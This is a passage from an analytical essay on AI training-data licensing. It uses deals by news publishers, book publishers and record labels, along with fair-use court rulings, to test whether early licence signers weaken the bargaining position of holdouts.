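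Ruth gets little from any of this, because her agency sells training videos and advertisements rather than films. On the day voting closed on the Pact deal, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other well-known actors asked the British government for "personality rights" in an open letter organised by Equity. These rights would let anyone, including people who have never acted, object to an unauthorised replica, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). British law has no general right to one's own image. If Parliament created one, an agency that cloned Ruth without asking would be breaking the law wherever she worked and whether or not she had joined a union. But her clients could still book the eight colleagues who had said yes.

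## Do early licensing deals weaken those who hold out? Publishers, authors and musicians

Ruth's agency does not disclose its licence terms, so nobody outside it can check whether her colleagues' signatures lowered her price. Newspapers, book publishers and record labels have made hundreds of deals with AI companies since 2023, and some of the prices are public. We can use those prices to test the claim that each licence reduces what the next person can gain by refusing.

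If works can replace each other, owners who sign late should get worse terms, as in the ten-creator example. But other owners' early deals can help an owner who has refused. She can quote their prices when she negotiates, and she can use the deals in court as evidence that developers could have licensed what they copied.

### Two reasons to pay a holdout

A developer may pay an owner to avoid a lawsuit it might lose, and to get material that improves its product. The most it will pay is roughly

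chance of losing in court × cost of losing + value of guaranteed access.

When other owners sign deals, they can raise a developer's chance of losing in court to a holdout and reduce the value of access to the holdout's work. Suppose a large newspaper group could win $100 million in court, and guaranteed access to its articles is worth $20 million to the developer. If the group has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the developer will pay up to $50 million to settle. If rivals' deals raise that chance to 40 per cent and reduce the value of access to $15 million, the developer will pay up to $55 million.

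A local newspaper that can't afford to sue can sell only access to its articles. If rivals' deals cut the value of that access from $50,000 to $10,000, the most the newspaper can get also falls by $40,000. These numbers are made up, but they show how the same deals could help one holdout and hurt another.

### What news publishers got, and when

The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, and Axel Springer, the German owner of *Politico* and *Bild*, signed with OpenAI that December. The New York Times had considered a deal but sued OpenAI and Microsoft the same month, according to Jurcys and Fenwick.

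The table below lists some of the main deals since then. The values come from Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), a public relations firm's tracker (Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals*, 2026), and the dataset that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2026).

| Date | Publisher | AI company | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
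| July 2023 | Associated Press | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13m a year for three years |
| April 2024 | Financial Times | OpenAI | $5m to $10m a year |
| May 2024 | Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) | OpenAI | About $16m a year |
| May 2024 | News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250m over five years |
| December 2024 | Future | OpenAI | "Not financially material" |
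| May 2025 | The New York Times | Amazon | $20m to $25m a year |
| March 2026 | News Corp | Meta | Up to $50m a year for at least three years |
| September 2026 | Publisher of The Times of India | OpenAI | About $5m a year, unconfirmed |
| September 2026 | Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3m a year, unconfirmed |

Most of these figures come from press reports that cite unnamed sources. Everything-PR found a dollar figure for only about one in five of the deals it lists, and Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 deals across all kinds of content by April 2026. Even the largest publishers disclose little about their deals. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported the magazine company's latest agreement this November but gave no price.

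News Corp and the Times are probably the best comparison between an early and a late signer. News Corp's newspapers and its Dow Jones division took in roughly $4.4 billion in the 2024 financial year, so OpenAI's $50 million a year was about 1 per cent of their revenue. The Times signed with Amazon a year later. Amazon's payment comes to a similar share, nearly 1 per cent of the Times's 2024 revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

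The two deals also differ in that Amazon bought recipes and sports coverage along with news, and OpenAI paid News Corp partly in credit for using its technology. But News Corp's second deal supports the same conclusion. Two years after the OpenAI deal, Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to the same amount per year for titles from fewer countries, although Meta had by then also signed CNN, Fox News and USA Today.

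The Times was also an unusual holdout. Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing deals, argues in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that the Times sued quickly because an earlier $100 million arrangement with Google had shown it what its content was worth. It refused OpenAI's terms and later accepted Amazon's. A publisher can turn down one buyer and sign with another because most licences are non-exclusive and there are several buyers, whereas Ruth has one agency. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, calls his company's approach "a woo and a sue" strategy, according to Engadget's *Meta signs a multimillion dollar AI licensing deal with News Corp*.

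A big deal can also bring in other buyers. According to Digiday's *A wish list with limits*, the agreement between Amazon and the Times added urgency to the market, and Google was reportedly talking to about 20 publishers soon afterwards. The models of the ten creators and of Ruth's roster have a single buyer, who gains from each signature. But if several buyers need the same newspaper, one buyer's deal may make the others more eager to license it.

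### Late signers outside the United States

Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to be signing one publisher per country, usually the largest. That policy would badly hurt publishers that hold out, because the second-largest newspaper could lose its chance of a deal once the largest signed.

In France, an early deal doesn't seem to have shut out rival publishers permanently. OpenAI signed *Le Monde* in March 2024, and in November 2026 it signed *Le Figaro* and the media division of the luxury group LVMH, which owns *Les Echos* and *Le Parisien*. Nobody has disclosed what any of the three received. If *Le Figaro* got, for example, half of what it would have got in 2024, the prediction that one publisher's deal reduces what others can get would still be right about France.

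The Indian Express asked in January 2025 to join the news agency ANI's lawsuit against OpenAI, while The Times of India stayed out. OpenAI reportedly signed licensing deals with both in September 2026, two months after the Delhi High Court had provisionally accepted its defence in the case. By then OpenAI had little reason to pay either publisher just to avoid losing in court, so it presumably also wanted their news. The reported fees fall within the $1 million to $5 million a year that OpenAI was said to be offering news organisations in 2024, so the price for such publishers had not visibly collapsed.

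The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and ended the suit with a commercial agreement in May 2026. That same month, CNN sued the AI search company Perplexity after the two failed to agree on a price. Failed negotiations like CNN's rarely produce a published figure, so the list of deals leaves out the holdouts who did worst.

What publishers license has also changed. Kelly says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that training is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50 per cent. More of the money now goes towards using current articles to answer questions. Digiday noticed the same shift in OpenAI's contracts by April 2025, when The Washington Post's announcement referred to summaries and links rather than training. Developers can replace an old archive more easily than a current exclusive story. The holdouts who did well after 2024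 may therefore have been selling something different from the first signers.

### Publishers nobody needs

Kelly describes medium-sized publishers as squeezed because they lack the lawyers that big publishers have and, unlike small publishers, can't be content with readers discovering them. OpenAI's head of intellectual property, Tom Rubin, told Axios for *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that the company's local-news partnerships served its mission and were not commercially necessary. The money a newspaper receives from such a partnership is closer to a grant than a price, and the newspaper would have little leverage if OpenAI stopped offering it.

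By June 2025, more than 500 publications had signed with ProRata, a startup that promises publishers half of its revenue. As far as Kelly knows, ProRata hasn't paid them yet. Some small publishers now license jointly, and Yahoo recently became the first buyer from one such collective (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

When publishers are paid by use, one publisher's decision to sign can reduce what others receive. Apple has set aside a pool of money for news in its Siri assistant and will divide it according to how much of each publisher's content it uses, according to sources cited in The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*. Suppose the pool holds $10 million and Siri uses every publisher equally. Five publishers would get $2 million each, and ten would get $1 million each. The tenth publisher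 to join would get half of what the fifth initially got, and its arrival would also lower everyone else's payment. Neither would happen if the pool grew with the number of publishers.

Falling income may lead more rights holders to sign than rivals' deals do. Roger Lynch, then chief executive of Condé Nast, told Congress in 2024 that many media companies could go out of business before litigation over AI ended. That August he signed with OpenAI and told staff that the money began to make up for revenue the company was losing as search traffic declined. Condé Nast has since joined a lawsuit against the AI company Cohere and licensed content to Amazon and Meta. Lynch's account resembles Ruth's fear of empty bookings, but the damage he described came mostly from technology companies rather than from other publishers' decisions to license.

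The people who wrote the articles seldom have a say in these deals. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven pay the original creators. *Le Monde*'s journalists receive 25 per cent because their union had the leverage to get it. News Corp's journalists receive nothing under its deal, so a reporter there can neither refuse nor get a lower price for signing late.

### A $2,500 offer to authors

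Book authors are sometimes asked for their consent. In November 2024 HarperCollins, one of the largest English-language publishers, invited some of its authors to let a technology company train AI models on their non-fiction books for three years. The company would pay $5,000 per title, which the publisher and author would split equally. A book would be included only if its author opted in.

The author's half comes to about $833 a year. The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith posted his offer online and called it "abominable". He told The A.V. Club that he might do it for a billion dollars, or whatever sum would let him stop working, since the technology was ultimately meant to replace his work. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, approved of HarperCollins asking authors first but thought half was far too much for the publisher to keep.

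Other publishers did not ask their authors for permission. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, received an initial fee of more than $10 million from Microsoft in 2024, and academics complained that they had learned of the deal only afterwards. The HarperCollins authors had a real choice by comparison. No client or reader would know who had refused, and $2,500 rarely determines whether a writer can pay the rent, so on Olsaretti's account most of them could probably sign or refuse voluntarily.

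It is less clear what their refusal achieved. According to Dai and colleagues, the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use where Anthropic had bought them, but not where it had downloaded them from pirate sites. If other courts agree, a developer that can't get a $5,000 licence could buy a copy of the book for $20 and train on that. The author would then have given up $2,500 without keeping her book out of AI training.

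She would still not have helped willingly, which matters if her objection is one of conscience. She would also have kept the right to license later at a better price, though that right is worth little if developers don't need a license. The authors who decided in late 2024 couldn't know how the courts would rule.

### Money from a lawsuit

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books, and a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval that September. It covers roughly 480,000 titles, at about $3,000 each before legal fees. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the money equally by default, so an author might receive up to $1,500.

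The settlement pays less than HarperCollins offered, but the author also gives up less. It releases Anthropic from claims about its past conduct and doesn't license future training. An author could also take both payments, because signing a licence with one developer didn't cancel her claim against another.

The settlement paid for a book only if it was in the pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded and its owner had registered the copyright in the United States in time. Refusing to license a book didn't in itself qualify its owner for payment, so an author who had turned down every licence but never registered her book got nothing. Large American publishers register their books routinely, but small presses, self-published writers and authors abroad do so much less often.

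The case did show that a small owner can gain when other people pursue a claim. Three writers sued, and their lawsuit produced payments for hundreds of thousands of books whose owners could never have afforded to sue. A class action includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, much as an extended collective licence does. In the earlier formula, the class action gave those owners a credible threat that none of them had alone. But the threat depended on the piracy, and a developer that buys its books would have much less to fear from the same kind of suit.

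### What artists can refuse after their label signs

Record labels at first refused to license their music to AI companies but later signed deals. In 2024, the large labels sued Suno and Udio, two companies whose AI systems generate songs. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and in November Warner settled with both companies and signed licensing deals with them. Universal's case against Suno continued.

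The labels' earlier refusal had not prevented either service from being built. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a report in which one of Suno's investors said he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had had label deals from the start, because it needed to make the product without constraints. Still, the refusal left the labels with a claim for unlicensed copying, which they could exchange for payment and some control over the next version. An owner of thousands of well-known recordings can wait and sue in this way. By contrast, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report prices for independent music of €0.30 to €2 per track, so a ten-song album would earn its maker between €3 and €20.

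A label usually owns the recordings, so it can lawfully sign a deal that the artist dislikes. But Warner said that its artists and songwriters would control whether new AI music used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. Universal's chief executive told staff that the company would not license a model that used an artist's voice, or built new songs from an artist's existing ones, without the artist's consent.

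These promises mostly cover a model's output. An opt-in that covers an artist's voice gives her the same veto that Ruth has over a replica. But Warner's list includes voices and compositions and doesn't mention recordings. If a label may license her recordings for training without asking her, she can stop users from making songs that sound like her, but a model can still be trained on her albums and used to make songs that compete with them.

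Even an opt-in that covered training would leave an artist exposed to her labelmates' decisions. Suppose that 80 of a label's 100 artists opt in and Suno can generate good pop songs from their recordings. The other 20 receive no share of the payments but still have to compete with the generated songs. A performer near the top of the charts may lose little, since her fans want to hear her specifically. Someone who earns a living from background music for cafés and videos is much easier to replace.

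Limits on distribution could protect artists who refuse to license their work better than the right to refuse does. Under Universal's deal, Udio agreed to keep the songs its users make inside its own service, where they can't take listeners from artists on Spotify. Warner's deal with Suno lets paying users download their songs, which puts much more pressure on artists who have refused, whatever the deal pays those who agreed. Neither label has published its contract, so artists have to rely on announcements to learn what their consent would cover and how much they would earn by giving it.

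### Refusing Google

Most website owners can ask an AI company's crawler, the program that collects pages, to stay away. Google is harder to refuse because it uses the same crawler for its search results and for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above them. A separate setting keeps pages out of the training of Google's Gemini models but not out of AI Overviews. A publisher can keep a page out of the summaries by forbidding Google to show any of its text, but this also removes the preview from the page's search listing.

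Penske Media, the owner of *Variety* and *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. According to Press Gazette, Penske complained that it couldn't block the summaries and still appear normally in search, so every article it published gave Google more material for them. Google called the claims meritless and said that AI Overviews send traffic to a wider range of sites.

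The evidence on traffic mostly supports the publishers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and in 15 per cent of visits to those without one. This comparison can't prove that the summaries were responsible, because people may click less when they ask the kinds of question for which Google shows a summary. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) gives better evidence of cause. According to Dai and colleagues, Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews divert traffic from the publishers whose content they summarise.

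A rough calculation shows why publishers put up with it. Penske says that about a fifth of the Google results linking to its sites come with an AI Overview. Pew's figures suggest that each summary cuts clicks by nearly half at most. At that rate, Penske would lose about 9 per cent of its visits from Google by staying, compared with all of them by leaving. The chief executive of People Inc. said this August that what the company gets from Google remains worthwhile despite falling search traffic (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*).

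This pressure differs from the kind Ruth faces. Google controls both the thing publishers need and the use they object to, and it chose to make publishers accept the second to get the first. Under the European rules on consent, that would be an unnecessary condition, and Penske can complain about it without blaming any other publisher. Google may be adding further conditions. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, in June 2026 Google was asking newspapers in a paid pilot scheme for broad rights over how it uses their content, and those that refused would lose their fees. By October the pilot covered more than 400 publications.

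Competition authorities have taken up the complaint. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. In January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search results.

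The British proposal would restore each publisher's right to refuse, but that right would do little for publishers whose information is available elsewhere. If one newspaper withdrew its report of an election result, Google could summarise another's. Readers would still get the answer without clicking, and the newspaper that refused would lose both the visit and the link in the summary. A site with reviews or investigations that nobody else has could do better. The proposal would therefore remove the penalty that Google imposes for refusing, but publishers could still lose out by refusing when others consent.

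### Do lost licence fees count in court?

Whether deals help holdouts legally depends on a dispute about fair use. American judges weigh four factors, including the effect of the copying on the market for the original work. If people read a pirated copy of a novel instead of buying it, the novelist's lost sales clearly count as market harm. It is less clear whether losing the fee a developer would have paid her for a training licence also counts.

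In its May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that where owners offer licences that meet developers' needs, the fair use factor on market harm will weigh against unlicensed training. Where obstacles make licensing impossible for some kinds of work, it added, there may be no market to harm. On this view, each deal helps other owners of similar work. News Corp's contract would help The New York Times show that newspapers have a market for training licences, but it would do less for a poet or a blogger whose work nobody licenses.

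A month later, two judges in California rejected this reasoning. In *Bartz*, the judge held that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to a market in licences for AI training. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other judge called the argument circular. Whenever someone copies without paying, the owner loses the fee for that use, so counting that fee would make this factor favour the owner in every case.

Owners can answer the circularity objection with a 1994 ruling against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The federal appeals court counted lost licence fees as harm, partly because a clearing house already sold licences for photocopying. It limited such claims to markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. A judge who follows that approach can ask whether people actually buy and sell the permission in question, and with hundreds of deals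 signed, the answer for news looks different than it did in 2023. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware had already counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

The California judges also disagreed about competition from a model's output. The judge in *Kadrey* thought a flood of AI-written books could harm authors' sales enough to defeat a fair-use defence in many cases. Meta won partly because the authors offered too little evidence of such harm, and Dai and colleagues note that the judge stressed that a better record could have changed the result. The judge in *Bartz* compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. If the *Kadrey* view prevails, the law would recognise the injury that matters most to a late signer, which is losing readers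 to a model trained on other people's books.

Later decisions have not resolved the conflict. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. The ruling strengthens the position of rightsholders who refuse to license in Germany, but it has no force in America. American judges have let several publishers' cases proceed, including one against Cohere. This doesn't decide whether lost licence fees count. The New York Times's case against OpenAI might settle that question, but it was still in its pre-trial stage in November 2026.

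Legal uncertainty affects owners unequally. A company such as News Corp can get a contract with a 40 per cent chance of winning in court, because developers know the company can pay for years of litigation. An illustrator with the same claim and the same chance may get no reply to her letter. Government statements also affect the chance of winning. In March 2026 the White House took the view that training is fair use, but left the decision to the courts.

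### Which prediction fits whom

For large owners, the evidence favours the second prediction. The Times got about the same share of its revenue as News Corp although it signed a year later, and News Corp sold similar rights twice at about the same yearly price. *Folha* and the record labels sued first and still got agreements. These owners have material that is hard to replace and enough money to sue, which fits the model in which large creators hold out longer. None of these cases shows that rivals' deals raised the price, since demand for news and music was growing at the same time.

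The substitution prediction fits small owners better. Local papers, independent musicians and most authors receive little or nothing, but this could have been true before anyone else signed. Showing that early deals weakened them would require evidence that a buyer offered less for similar work after signing others.

Published contracts could settle whether early deals weaken those who hold out, if they gave more than the headline sum. Researchers would need the date, the yearly cash payment, any credits or technology provided, the amount of material, and whether the buyer may train on it or only quote from it. They would also need the offers that owners turned down. They could then compare what one AI company offered two regional newspapers of the same size, one before the country's largest paper signed and one after. If the second offer was lower for the same rights, that would suggest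 that the first paper was wise to sign early and that the largest paper's deal had weakened the second paper's position.

Publishing the terms of licensing deals can hurt sellers, because a low early price that everyone can see may become the standard. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and deal structures set now will be hard to change later. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the contracts in confidence and publishing only averages for each size of owner.

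Renewals would be the easiest deals to examine first, because the owner stays the same while the number of other signers grows. Future (2026) announced on 3 December that it had renewed its OpenAI agreement, which it had once described as not financially material. Axel Springer's three-year deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth about $13 million a year, dates from December 2023, so its original term is ending now. If OpenAI pays much less for the same rights on renewal, even a large publisher that signed early will have reason to think that the hundreds of deals since then have weakened its bargaining position.
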